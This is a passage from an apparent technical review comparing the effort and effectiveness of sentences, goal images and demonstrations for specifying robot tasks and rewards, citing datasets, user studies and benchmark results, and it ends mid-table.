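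A demonstration takes at least as long as the task. *Galaxea Open-World Dataset and G0 Dual-System VLA Model* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large collection of recordings of a two-armed mobile robot in homes, shops, restaurants and offices. Yao and colleagues put it at 100,000 recordings in about 500 hours, an average of about 18 seconds each. The table compares it with three other collections. DROID comes from *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), and the Fourier figures come from the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026). The TRI-Ramen figures come from *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026) and cover only that collection's real robots.

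| Dataset | Recordings | Hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxea | 100,000 | 500 | 18 seconds |
| DROID | 76,000 | 350 | 17 seconds |
| Fourier ActionNet | 30,000 | 140 | 17 seconds |
| TRI-Ramen | 46,063 | 478 | 37 seconds |

Sources disagree on how many recordings Galaxea contains. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists 20,500 in the same 500 hours, which would make them an average of 88 seconds long. But Liang and colleagues counted 108,118 when they trained Robometer on the dataset, so the higher figure is probably right for the version that researchers use. The lower figure may count longer sessions that others split up.

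Recording time doesn't include resetting the scene or repeating failed attempts. In DROID, about 16,000 attempts failed, or 17% of the total. The project involved 50 people and 18 robots over 12 months, and produced an average of seven hours of successful recordings per person. These people presumably had other work, but most of the effort of collecting demonstrations lies outside the recordings. Each site also needed a robot arm with a gripper, three stereo cameras, a virtual-reality headset for steering, a laptop and a desk on wheels.

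Recording human hands is faster. *World Guidance* (2026) reports about 450 recordings an hour from people wearing virtual-reality equipment, or eight seconds each, with no robot present. But such recordings may not be enough by themselves. *Hand2Robot* (2026) trained policies to place a vase, open a box and insert toast, and reports these average success rates:

| Robot demonstrations per task | Recordings of human hands per task | Success |
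|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 48.3% |
| 40 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 60 | 0 | 81.7% |
| 0 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 100 | 80.0% |

A hundred recordings of hands replaced nearly 40 robot demonstrations, but only when the policy also trained on 20 other robot demonstrations. The policies learned from the demonstrated actions, and inferring a reward might require a different number of demonstrations.

### Adding a kind of scene

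A sentence needs no extra words for a new kind of scene, provided that the model can cope with it.

The effort of taking another photograph depends on what has to change in the scene. If the book is already on the shelf, the person can switch off the lamp and take another picture in seconds. To show a different shelf, they have to shelve the book again, and to show a different wall, they have to go to another room.

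Demonstrations also require moving the robot. At the start of every DROID session, the collector wheeled the desk to a new place, chose camera positions, calibrated the cameras with a printed checkerboard and listed the possible tasks. The collector then recorded up to 100 attempts, or about 20 minutes, before moving on. The software periodically prompted changes such as different lighting or an extra object, which added some variety without another move.

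Most teams avoid much of this work by making many recordings in each place. The totals Khazatsky and colleagues list for earlier datasets work out to about 4,500 recordings per scene for Open X-Embodiment and 2,500 for BridgeData V2, compared with 135 for DROID. The figure is 26 for Dobb-E, where people used a hand-held tool, which is much easier to carry into another kitchen than a robot arm on a desk.

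Deliberately varying the demonstrations within a single project also takes a lot of time. *MM-ABC* (2026) recorded over 30 hours of demonstrations for just over 40 tasks, or roughly 45 minutes per task, while varying the starting positions, layouts, distracting objects, scene appearance and camera views.

### Checking that the system understood

A person can check a reward by looking at recorded attempts and comparing their own judgment with the score. How many attempts they need depends on how common the error is. Twenty random attempts have a 95% chance of including an error as common as the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' cabinet experiment, but a rarer error can take hundreds, just as it can take hundreds of photographs to include a rare variant.

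Answering yes or no about a picture is quick. VICE-RAQ needed only 25 to 75 answers per task, but they were spread over 90 minutes to four hours of practice, so the person had to stay nearby. Comparing two motions takes longer, partly because the system has to generate them. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. Participants preferred the method to learning from demonstrations alone, but the study found no evidence that it was easier to use.

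Better questions reduce the number a person has to answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee, consistently keeping the mug away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot uses the demonstrations to identify what the person neglected, then shows two motions that differ in that respect and tells the person what to look at. This avoids asking for more demonstrations from someone who has already struggled to give them. In simulation, this way of choosing questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot had asked only a few. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward.

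### What user studies have measured

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) timed ten adults with paralysis as they told a kitchen robot how fast to move, how close to come and how often to notify them. Each participant watched videos of the robot and used all three methods in the table.

| Method | Average time | Amount of input |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 minutes 10 seconds | Settings for seven situations |
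| Free comments | 6 minutes 16 seconds | 73 words on average |
| Comparing pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 minutes | 41 of 153 comparisons |

The comparisons took about 44 seconds each, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated them as more demanding than free comments on every scale of NASA-TLX, a standard measure of workload. Free comments took longer than the questionnaire, but participants found them less demanding mentally and physically, so time alone can be a poor measure of effort. The sample was small, at ten people, and they were expressing preferences about how the robot behaved, not describing a goal from scratch.

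Other studies compare ways of giving demonstrations. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to guide a robot's arm by hand than to steer it with a virtual-reality controller or a 3D mouse, but they preferred steering for large-scale data collection. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), 24 participants reported significantly less work when they drew a figure with a marker in their own hand than when they guided a robot through it.

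None of these studies had the same people give the same goal as a sentence, a photograph and a demonstration, so a comparison of all three has to rely partly on assumptions about how long each one takes.

### The fixed cost behind a cheap sentence

Specifying a goal in a sentence takes a user little effort partly because other people have already given demonstrations. Robometer was trained on over a million recordings. If these averaged 18 seconds, they total about 5,000 hours. Divided among one user's 50 goals, that would be 100 hours per goal, but divided among a million goals it is 18 seconds each. Most of the recordings were made to train policies, so the reward model added little to the work of collecting them.

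Describing recordings in writing can take longer than making them. Khazatsky and colleagues had online workers write up to three instructions for each DROID recording, for a maximum of 228,000. If each instruction took 30 seconds, writing that many would take 1,900 hours, over five times the length of the recordings.

Later steps can be automated. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022), people described only 2,800 of 80,000 recordings, with two descriptions each, after seeing the first and last frames. The researchers then generated further instructions automatically. Lee and colleagues likewise had people check only RoboReward's test examples. In a simulator, a script can write the descriptions from the objects' positions. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) used such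 a script for 50,000 episodes.

If the model fails in the user's kitchen, some of the one-time setup work falls to the user. They may have to label attempts of their own to retrain it, or write rules for spatial relations, as Mahmoudieh and colleagues did.

### Fifty goals in ten kinds of scene

Suppose a person has 50 goals for a household robot, and each has to hold in ten kinds of scene. The comparison counts only that person's time and makes these assumptions:

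- A sentence takes one minute to write, and one sentence per goal is enough.
- Each goal needs 80 photographs, the number Singh and colleagues used, with eight in each kind of scene. Arranging the objects and taking a photograph takes 30 seconds.
- Each goal needs 60 demonstrations, with six in each kind of scene. A demonstration takes one minute, which allows for 18 seconds of recording, 30 seconds of resetting and a failure rate of 17%.
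- The person prepares each kind of scene once, for all 50 goals. This takes 20 minutes for photographs and an hour for demonstrations.
- Checking one recorded attempt takes 20 seconds, and the recordings already exist.

| Specification | Total time |
|---|---|
| Sentences, unchecked | 0.8 hours |
| Sentences, checked on 20 attempts per goal | 6.4 hours |
| Photographs, unchecked | 37 hours |
| Sentences, checked on 20 attempts per goal in every kind of scene | 56 hours |
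| Demonstrations, unchecked | 60 hours |

With a light check, sentences are still by far the cheapest. But that check covers only 20 attempts per goal, two in each kind of scene. If the model makes mistakes in half of all attempts in dim rooms and nowhere else, the check will miss the problem a quarter of the time. The thorough check avoids this but makes sentences more expensive than photographs.

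The ranking changes only if the person trusts the photographs without checking them. A classifier trained on 80 images can also be wrong, and checking it just as thoroughly would add 56 hours to the 37. If every specification gets the same check, sentences again take the least time.

The model may also misread some of the goals. Suppose the light check catches every misreading and the person specifies those goals again with photographs. If the model misreads a share q of the goals, the total in hours is

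6.4 + 3.3 + 33.3q

where 3.3 is the time needed to prepare the scenes and 33.3 is the time needed to photograph all 50 goals. The total is 16 hours if the model misreads a fifth of the goals and 26 hours if it misreads half. Starting with sentences saves time unless the model misreads more than about 80% of them. If the person has to fall back on demonstrations instead, photographing everything from the start becomes cheaper once the model misreads about 40%.

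A person who doesn't check the model's readings saves nearly six hours but doesn't know which goals it misread. If it misread a fifth of them and the robot practised each goal for three hours, the robot would spend 30 hours learning to do the wrong thing.

The number of photographs needed is the least certain assumption. Singh and colleagues' 80 images of the book task all showed the same shelf. If every kind of scene needed 80 of its own, the total would rise from 37 to 337 hours. One photograph per goal in each kind of scene would take 7.5 hours, still more than the lightly checked sentences. If each goal only has to hold in one kind of scene, eight photographs per goal would take 3.7 hours in total, less than the 6.4 hours for sentences checked on 20 attempts each.

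The longer the task, the more time photographs take compared with sentences. Under these assumptions, the person arranges 4,000 finished scenes by hand, which is the work Cui and colleagues object to, on a large scale. If each scene takes three minutes instead of 30 seconds, the photographs take over 200 hours, while the sentences still take less than one.

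## Which specification does best on the same tasks?

Several studies gave one system different kinds of goal, and their results differ on which kind works best. In a simulated kitchen, finished tasks were identified far more accurately from pictures than from sentences, but on a real robot, sentences conveyed new tasks far better than videos did. Most of these studies used the goal as an input to a trained policy. Three computed a score from it, and of those, only RoboCLIP trained policies on scores from both sentences and videos.

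### Ranking images from a simulated kitchen

Cui and colleagues tested whether a pretrained model could recognise a finished task from different kinds of goal. They recorded a simulated arm turning stove knobs and opening a microwave and cabinet doors, and added noise to its movements so that some attempts failed. The model scored every image by its similarity to the goal, and the researchers counted how many of the 25 highest-scoring images showed the task completed. Such a score could serve as a reward, but they did not train a policy on it in this test.

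| Goal | CLIP | MoCo | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the same simulated kitchen | 90.8% | 86.8% | 77.7% |
| Images from the internet | 60.7% | 43.3% | 29.9% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Text | 9.8% | – | – |

Choosing images at random would give 11.4%. MoCo and ResNet-50 are image models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and they can't take text as input.

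The average for text includes one success, a cabinet door for which 46% of the top images were correct, compared with 5.3% at random. On the other five tasks, text averaged 2.6%, while random choice would give 12.6%. The score tended to rank wrong images above correct ones on those tasks, which is worse for a reward than ranking them at random. The test was harder when the images to be ranked came from all the tasks together. CLIP then scored 77% with images from the same kitchen, 37% with internet images, 17% with drawings and 0% with text.

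### Comparing changes instead of scenes

An internet photograph of an open microwave differs from the robot's view in almost everything except the open door, which is why Cui and colleagues compared before-and-after changes. With g₀ for the picture of the starting state and g for the picture of the goal, the score is

S(o) = cos(φ(o) − φ(o₀), φ(g) − φ(g₀))

where φ is the encoder, o is the current camera image, o₀ is the first one, and cos is the cosine similarity.

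Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the style of the kitchen and one for how far the door is open. The internet pictures are (5, 0) with the door closed and (5, 1) with it open, while the robot's kitchen goes from (−3, 0) to (−3, 1). If we compare the scenes directly, the robot's finished scene has a cosine similarity of −0.87 to the goal picture, barely higher than the −0.98 it had at the start. But both changes are (0, 1), so the difference score is 1, the maximum.

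Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a change. In this example, a door that is a tenth open also scores 1, because (0, 0.1) points the same way as (0, 1). The straight-line distance between the two changes would distinguish them.

The 9.8% figure for text may understate what CLIP could do with a sentence if it was computed using cosine similarity. In a preliminary comparison, cosine similarity worked best for image goals, but straight-line distance worked best for text. Cui and colleagues write that they then mainly used the best-performing choices, but they describe the results in the table as using cosine similarity and never state which measure produced the text figure. Even if it was cosine similarity, straight-line distance might not have raised the figure, because the preliminary comparison used a different test of accuracy.

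### More pictures, real videos and a trained policy

More goal images generally helped. The researchers drew different numbers of images from a set of 50 per task, matched each with the most similar starting image, and averaged the scores. The number of images needed varied by task, consistent with the earlier argument that no fixed number can be right.

CLIP's lead in the kitchen did not carry over to real video, where it did worst of the three models. The researchers used hand-held clips of people opening drawers, laptops and other objects, and specified each goal with frames from another clip. The camera shook and hands often hid the object, but these problems affected all three models. CLIP's success rate was 47%, while MoCo and ResNet-50 both reached about 90%. When the clips showed seven kinds of object mixed together, CLIP scored 6%, ResNet-50 49% and MoCo 55%.

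Cui and colleagues used the score as a reward only with internet images, not with text. When they selected goal images with high similarity, a policy that learned from stored attempts labelled with this reward earned 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for a policy that copied the same attempts.

These results are from 2022 and cover only models available by then. A year later, Rocamonde and colleagues used a larger CLIP model and a single sentence to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, so CLIP's failure in this kitchen doesn't show that sentences can't provide a reward.

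### A reward from one sentence or one video

RoboCLIP makes a more direct comparison possible, because it computes a reward from either a sentence or a video in the same way. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, used a video-and-language model that had learned from short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with descriptions. The model turns the robot's whole attempt into a vector z_v, and the sentence or demonstration video into a vector z_d. The robot receives no reward until the end of the attempt, when it receives

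r = z_d · z_v

A simulated arm learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button when the reward was specified by sentences such as "robot closing green drawer". This reward worked better than GAIL and AIRL, which had access to the true state but received only one demonstration, far fewer than they usually need. On harder tasks, the arm sometimes approached the right object but didn't complete the task.

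Sontakke and colleagues used the same simulated kitchen as Cui and colleagues but gave the system one video of a robot. They thought the kitchen looked unlike the model's training videos, which makes it hard to connect a sentence to the scene. A video from the same kitchen avoids this problem because the model only has to detect similar motion in two similar-looking scenes. The arm learned to move a kettle and open two cabinets.

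The robot also learned some of the demonstrator's habits, which a sentence would not have specified. The demonstrator once opened a sliding cabinet with a wide, circular sweep, and the robot copied the sweep, missed the handle and had to adjust. In another demonstration, the demonstrator twisted their wrist unnecessarily, and the robot copied the twist and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge.

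A third set of experiments used videos from outside the robot's environment, including a cartoon hand pressing a red button and a person opening a fridge. The researchers tested both a sentence and a video only for the button task. One task with a cartoon video is too little evidence to show which gives the better reward.

Adding more videos made RoboCLIP perform worse, although adding more pictures had helped Cui and colleagues. This is surprising because both methods do almost the same calculation. Averaging an attempt's similarity to several examples is the same as comparing it with their average vector. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that the average of several videos may not match any successful attempt. The pictures showed only the beginning and end of a task, which vary less than the routes between them, so their average was more likely to be meaningful.

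The researchers also tried using CLIP to compute the reward from a sentence and only the final image, but the robot learned almost nothing. But all the RoboCLIP results depend on the simulator's true reward, which a user wouldn't have. The researchers trained for a fixed number of steps and then used that reward to choose the best policy.

### Sentences against videos of people

In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) conditioned a policy on the goal, given as either a sentence or a video of a person doing the task. They collected 25,877 robot demonstrations of 100 tasks and 18,726 videos of people doing the same tasks, and trained the policy to imitate the robot demonstrations. They then tested it on tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations, such as "place bottle in red bowl".

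The training tasks came from two families that used different objects. Four of the new tasks used objects from one family, while the others mixed objects from both. The table gives average success rates. For comparison, the researchers tested a policy that received only a code number for each training task.

| Tasks | Task code | Sentence | Video of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 training tasks | 42% | 40% | 24% |
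| 4 new tasks, objects from one family | – | 47.5% | 19% |
| 24 new tasks, mixed objects | – | 29% | 2% |

Across the new tasks, the policy succeeded 32% of the time with sentences and 4% with videos. On the training tasks, it did nearly as well with a sentence as with the code, so the sentence conveyed a familiar task almost perfectly. Most failures on new tasks with sentences happened in the last centimetre of movement, for example when the gripper didn't close or let go.

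The comparison favours sentences because their encoder had already learned from a lot of text in many languages, while the video encoder had to learn from the project's own recordings. Training also pushed each video's embedding towards that of the matching sentence. In effect, the system had to translate the video into a sentence before acting, so mistakes in translation added to mistakes in acting. Videos did better on only one task, wiping a tray with a sponge, where the policy succeeded in 28% of attempts with videos and none with sentences.

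The result shows that sentences worked much better in this system, but a better video encoder might have narrowed the gap considerably.

### Sketches, photographs and vague instructions

Sundaresan and colleagues also conditioned policies, but trained all of them on the same set of about 80,000 robot recordings. RT-1, an existing policy, took a sentence as input. A second policy had nearly the same design but took a goal image, and a third took a sketch. A program made the training sketches by turning the final image of each recording into a line drawing.

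The researchers tested six skills on a real robot, with 15 arrangements of objects for each. They then added five to nine irrelevant objects to the scene in one test and used unclear instructions in another. The table shows the distance in pixels between where objects ended up and where they should have been. The first row averages this distance over the six skills. The table also shows how often the robot retried excessively, which sometimes knocked things off the tabletop.

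| Test | Error, sentence | Error, sketch | Error, goal image | Retrying, sentence | Retrying, sketch | Retrying, goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary skills | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| Irrelevant objects added | – | 4.8 | 8.0 | – | 13% | 67% |
| Unclear instruction | 8.0 | 4.5 | – | 40% | 13% | – |

On the ordinary skills, pictures gave slightly more precise results as measured by pixel distance, but that measure can miss whether the task was done. When the task was to stand a can upright, the policies given sketches or goal images often put it in the right place but left it lying down. Their pixel errors were still smaller than RT-1's, even though RT-1 usually stood the can up. The can's orientation is only one detail among many in a picture, so a policy can miss a requirement that the word "upright" makes explicit.

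Irrelevant objects caused serious problems for the policy given goal images. It often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. The irrelevant objects were not in the goal image, so the current scene differed from it in many ways that didn't matter. The policy given sketches did much better, but part of its advantage may come from more varied training. It had learned from line drawings, coloured drawings, outlines and photographs, while the goal-image policy had learned only from photographs. The researchers didn't test sentences in this setting.

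There were three kinds of unclear instruction. "Move apple near orange" was ambiguous because there were several oranges. "Move left apple near orange" was clear to a person but worded unlike the training instructions. "Complete the rainbow" left the robot to work out which object was missing. The test combines sentences that leave out information with sentences that RT-1 couldn't interpret, and a better language model could fix only some of these failures. A sketch of the finished scene showed exactly what the person wanted, so the design of the test almost guaranteed that sketches would do better.

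### Finding objects in unfamiliar homes

Navigation allows a simpler comparison because the robot only has to reach an object. In *GOAT-Bench*, Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024) gave simulated robots a category name such as "couch", a description of a particular object, or a picture of it. The robots searched scans of real homes that they had not seen in training. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the object in at most 500 actions.

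The best kind of goal depended on the system. One system built a map, stored views of the objects it found, and compared each new goal with those views. Another used a separately trained policy for each kind of goal. The mapping system beat the separate policies on category names (29.4% against 25.8%) and on descriptions (by about 5 points), but trailed them by about 15 points on pictures.

Their advantage with pictures probably comes from the encoder used for picture goals, CroCo-v2, which learns to recognise the same scene from different viewpoints. A third system used CLIP for every kind of goal and did much worse. It succeeded 25.7% of the time with category names but only 16.8% overall. The three kinds of goal were about equally common, so it must have averaged about 12% with descriptions and pictures. Khanna and colleagues suggest that CLIP misses the details that distinguish one couch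 from another, which would affect both descriptions and pictures.

Some descriptions may also have been at fault. The researchers produced them automatically, using object positions from the simulator, a vision model and ChatGPT. One described a couch as "on the left side of the room", which depends on where the robot enters.

The researchers also tested the systems with reworded descriptions and with random noise added to the pictures. Rewording reduced success in all three systems, while noise had little effect on the two that used learned policies. But adding noise is a milder test than moving the furniture or photographing the object in different light.

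### Comparisons from 2026

More recently, *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well much stronger vision-language models could estimate progress, which a reward model needs to do. Each model received a demonstration, either as a series of pictures or as a list of written steps, and one image from partway through the task. It then estimated what percentage of the task was complete. The researchers didn't use these estimates to train a robot.

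The table gives the correlation between the estimated and correct orders of images from the same task, where 1 means the two orders match. ProgressLM-3B is a small model that the researchers trained on other tasks of this kind.

| Model | Pictures, same camera view | Pictures, different view | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
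| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Pictures worked better for all five, even when they came from another camera. The advantage was smaller and less consistent when the researchers measured the error in each estimate. GPT-5 mini was equally accurate with written steps and with pictures from a different view. Of the 13 models without special training, four, mostly weaker ones, had smaller errors with written steps than with pictures.

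The test gave pictures a large advantage because the image to be judged came from the same recording as the demonstration and showed the same objects in the same places. A model could find the most similar picture in the demonstration and report roughly how far along that picture was, without understanding the task. Changing the camera makes this harder, but the objects are still arranged the same way. A user who moved the furniture after recording a demonstration would not have this advantage.

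Other 2026 papers that conditioned policies give more limited evidence. *π0.7* (2026) reports that generated pictures of the next stage can often make a goal clearer than an instruction. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. Like SuSIE's edited images, these pictures start from the robot's current view, so they match the scene. *AR-WAM* (2026) found that replacing visual prompts with text reduced average success by 13.0% under identical training. But these prompts mark objects in the current scene, so the robot doesn't have to find them, and they don't show the finished task.

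*GIFT* (2026) adapted an existing policy that had originally learned to follow instructions. When the researchers kept the goal images but removed the instructions during adaptation, success fell to 0% in both grasping and stacking. This mainly shows that the policy couldn't work without an input it relied on, so it is only weak evidence that instructions work better than goal images.

### Do the results conflict?

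According to a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, language tends to leave out physical details, and visual goals are sensitive to changes in viewpoint, appearance and layout. If so, goal images should do best in the scene where they were taken and worse elsewhere. The table sorts the main comparisons by what changed.

| What changed | Study | What did better | Main reason for caution |
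|---|---|---|---|
| The object shown in the goal picture | Cui and colleagues | Internet images over text | The measure used for text is unclear |
| The combination of objects | Jang and colleagues | Sentences over videos | The sentence encoder had far more training |
| Positions of objects | Sundaresan and colleagues | Pictures, slightly, except for standing cans upright | Each picture showed the exact arrangement wanted |
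| Irrelevant objects nearby | Sundaresan and colleagues | Sketches over goal images | No test with sentences |
| Camera view | *ProgressLM* | Pictures over written steps | The demonstration and test image came from one recording |
| The home | Khanna and colleagues | Depended on the system | Different encoders for different goals |

Changing the object did make pictures less useful. CLIP's success in the kitchen fell from 90.8% to 60.7% when the goal images came from the internet, but text still did far worse. Jang and colleagues' results fit the prediction better. When the new tasks mixed objects from both families, success fell by nearly 40% with sentences and by about 90% with videos. These drops are stronger evidence than the overall gap between 32% and 4%, because each is measured against earlier results with the same kind of goal. Still, an encoder with little training is also likely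 to do worse with unfamiliar combinations, and the mixed tasks may have been harder in other ways.

The results for position show that a picture is a good way to specify where things should go. They provide little evidence about invariance, since position was part of what the person wanted.

Extra objects in the background affected performance much less when the goal was a sketch than when it was a photograph. Both show positions, but a sketch leaves out most irrelevant details. This suggests that the detail in photographs causes the problem, which may not affect all visual goals.

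The opposite results of Cui and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues are easier to reconcile, because their models were trained differently. In the simulated kitchen, CLIP had to connect sentences to unfamiliar graphics without any further training. Sontakke and colleagues considered the same kitchen a poor match for their own model and used a video there. Jang and colleagues' policy had learned from thousands of demonstrations what its sentences meant on that robot's table. Equally clear sentences can therefore fail in one system and work well in the other.

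Stronger models don't necessarily narrow the gap between sentences and pictures. In *ProgressLM*, the correlation for written steps rose from 0.08 with the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 0.56 with GPT-5, while the correlation for pictures rose from 0.33 to 0.89, so the gap widened. However, the pictures in this test came from the same scene the models had to judge.

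## Does it help to combine them?

A person shows a robot how to put a blue cup into a red bin on the left. The next day, the scene contains a white cup and a small blue table, with the red bin now on the right and a green bin on the left. The demonstration doesn't show whether the person cared about the object's colour or its shape, or about the bin's colour or its position. It therefore fits four goals, each of which now requires a different action.

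The sentence "put the blue object in the left bin" picks out one of the four goals consistent with the demonstration, but a robot may not know all the words. Suppose "blue" never appeared in its training tasks, but its language model gives the word an embedding close to those of "red" and "green". The robot can then infer that the object's colour and the bin's position matter, but not which colour to look for. If there are eight possible colours, the sentence leaves eight possible goals. Only one of these is also among the demonstration's four, because the demonstration shows what blue looks like, so the robot should put the table in the left bin.

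The same argument works with probabilities. Let h be a candidate goal, d the demonstration and ℓ the sentence. If the person's choice of words depends only on the goal, and not on the details of the demonstration, then

p(h | d, ℓ) ∝ p(h) · p(d | h) · p(ℓ | h)

If either input rules out a goal, that goal gets a probability of 0. The second input helps only if it rules out goals that the first one left. "Put the blue cup in the red bin on the left" describes the demonstration more fully, but it keeps all four goals because it doesn't indicate which details matter. A mistake in either input can rule out the right goal, and the other input can't restore it.

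### DeL-TaCo

Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, tested this idea with a system called DeL-TaCo, a policy conditioned on a sentence and a demonstration at once. It has three networks:

- A small pretrained language model, miniLM, turns the sentence into a vector. Its weights stay fixed.
- An image network, trained from scratch, turns the demonstration into another vector. It receives only the first and last frames, so the "demonstration" is really a pair of before-and-after pictures.
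- The policy network takes the camera image and outputs the arm's next movement. The demonstration's vector rescales and shifts the features in its image layers, while the sentence's vector joins at a later stage, along with the arm's joint angles.

In Yu and Mooney's DeL-TaCo, the policy learns by imitating 200 recordings of each training task. A contrastive loss like CLIP's also trains the image network to match each demonstration to its own sentence among those of other tasks. Jang and colleagues' BC-Z instead trained the vectors for the demonstration and the sentence to be the same, so the demonstration adds little to the sentence. When Yu and Mooney tried that kind of loss in DeL-TaCo, they found that success on new tasks fell from 25.8% to 12.5%.

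In each task, a simulated arm had to put one of three objects into one of two bins. The instruction identified the object by its name, colour or shape, and the bin by its colour, side (left or right) or depth (front or back). With 50 descriptions of objects and six of bins, there were 300 tasks. A single demonstration fits nine of them, since the object and the bin can each be described in three ways.

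In the harder test, the policy trained on 198 tasks and attempted the other 102, which involved new objects, colours and shapes. In the easier one, the policy had already handled every object, and only the colours and shapes in the instructions were new. Each new task came with one sentence, one demonstration or both.

| Policy input | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes only |
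|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| Demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| Task code, with training on the test tasks | 69.3% | 61.7% |

Using both inputs beat the better single input by 5.0 points in the harder test and 6.2 in the easier one. With three training runs each, these gaps are only about 2 and 1.4 times their standard errors. The combination also did best when CLIP supplied both vectors, though by just 1.4 points. All the scores are low; for comparison, a robot that never dropped anything and put a random object in a random bin would succeed 17% of the time.

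The better single input depended on whether the objects were new. With new objects, the sentences described things the policy had never handled, and a picture of the object was more useful. The sentence did better with familiar objects, where Yu and Mooney suggest that demonstrations are more ambiguous. They give the example of a blue cup in the demonstration and a blue table in the new scene.

To measure how much a sentence helps, the researchers trained the demonstration-only policy further on each test task. It scored 24.6% with 25 extra demonstrations per task and 26.1% with 50, so they conclude that one sentence helped about as much as 50 demonstrations. The score changed so little between 25 and 50 demonstrations that this estimate is very uncertain, and 25 may have been enough. Even so, writing a sentence takes much less time than recording 25 demonstrations.

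Another of their experiments more directly tests the argument about complementary constraints. The scene contained two identical objects, and the sentence didn't specify which one to move. The demonstration showed which object to move but left the bin ambiguous. The policy succeeded 18.4% of the time with the sentence, 27.5% with the demonstration and 30.5% with both. Although neither input could determine the goal alone, using both raised the success rate only 3 percentage points above the demonstration's, about as much as the standard error. Most attempts failed even with both inputs, so errors in interpreting or carrying out the task probably hid much of the benefit of combining them.

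### Words that tell the learner what to ignore

DeL-TaCo produces a policy, but a sentence can also help a learner infer a reward from demonstrations. In the rug example, a thousand demonstrations of a person walking straight past the rug could not show whether they cared about staying off it, but the sentence "keep off the rug" would.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used sentences in this way for a robot arm that carried a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state was a list of 19 numbers giving the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of the other things. The language model GPT-4o received the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marked each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the gripper and the laptop should be marked relevant.

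The reward model then trained on the demonstrations with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, plus a penalty. For each number j marked irrelevant, the system changed that number at random to get an altered state s⁽ʲ⁾, and added

|r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

to the loss, where r(s | ℓ) is the reward for state s under sentence ℓ. The penalty is 0 only if the reward stays the same, so it trains the reward to be invariant to whatever the sentence leaves out. The person doesn't have to vary those things in the demonstrations.

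In simulation, the researchers tested whether the learned reward scored the better of two trajectories higher. A model that received the sentence as an ordinary input, without the penalty, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. They then tried the method on a real robot arm with 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. When they used the learned reward to choose a trajectory, the loss compared with the best available choice was 44.8% smaller than without the penalty. With perfect relevance labels in place of GPT-4o's, it was 59.4% smaller.

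The demonstrations can also clarify the sentence. If the person only says "stay away", another language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm swung wide of the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". It found the intended meaning in 76.4% of cases. On preferences absent from training, the rewritten instructions combined with the penalty gave a 21.4% higher success rate at picking the better trajectory than vague instructions without the penalty.

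| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Rewritten | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Marking too much as relevant only wastes some of the benefit. Missing something relevant is worse, because the penalty then makes the reward less responsive to something the person cares about. Rewriting vague instructions greatly reduced the first error but slightly increased the second.

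This is the clearest evidence that words can replace some of the variety in a set of demonstrations. But the method needs a state made of named parts, which a camera image doesn't provide.

### Drawing the goal from a sentence

A system can also turn the sentence into a goal image. *DALL-E-Bot* (2022) generated goal images with DALL-E 2, an image generator trained on pictures from the web, so that users didn't have to do the task themselves first. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced SuSIE, further trained a general image editor on videos with written labels so that it could draw the next stage of the task. *GIFT* prompted an image generator to produce a picture with the current scene on the left and the same scene after the task on the right.

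Because these pictures start from the robot's own view, nobody has to photograph each room. But the generator may move the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or add things that don't exist.

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, measured how much such mistakes reduce success by giving the same trained policies pictures from different generators. Their own generator, SGE-Goal, marks where the objects to be moved are, predicts the area where they will end up, and then draws the finished scene using both. The table gives success rates on CALVIN, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The GR-MG policy received the sentence as well as the picture.

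| Source of the picture | GR-MG, one step | GR-MG, five steps | GHIL-Glue, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
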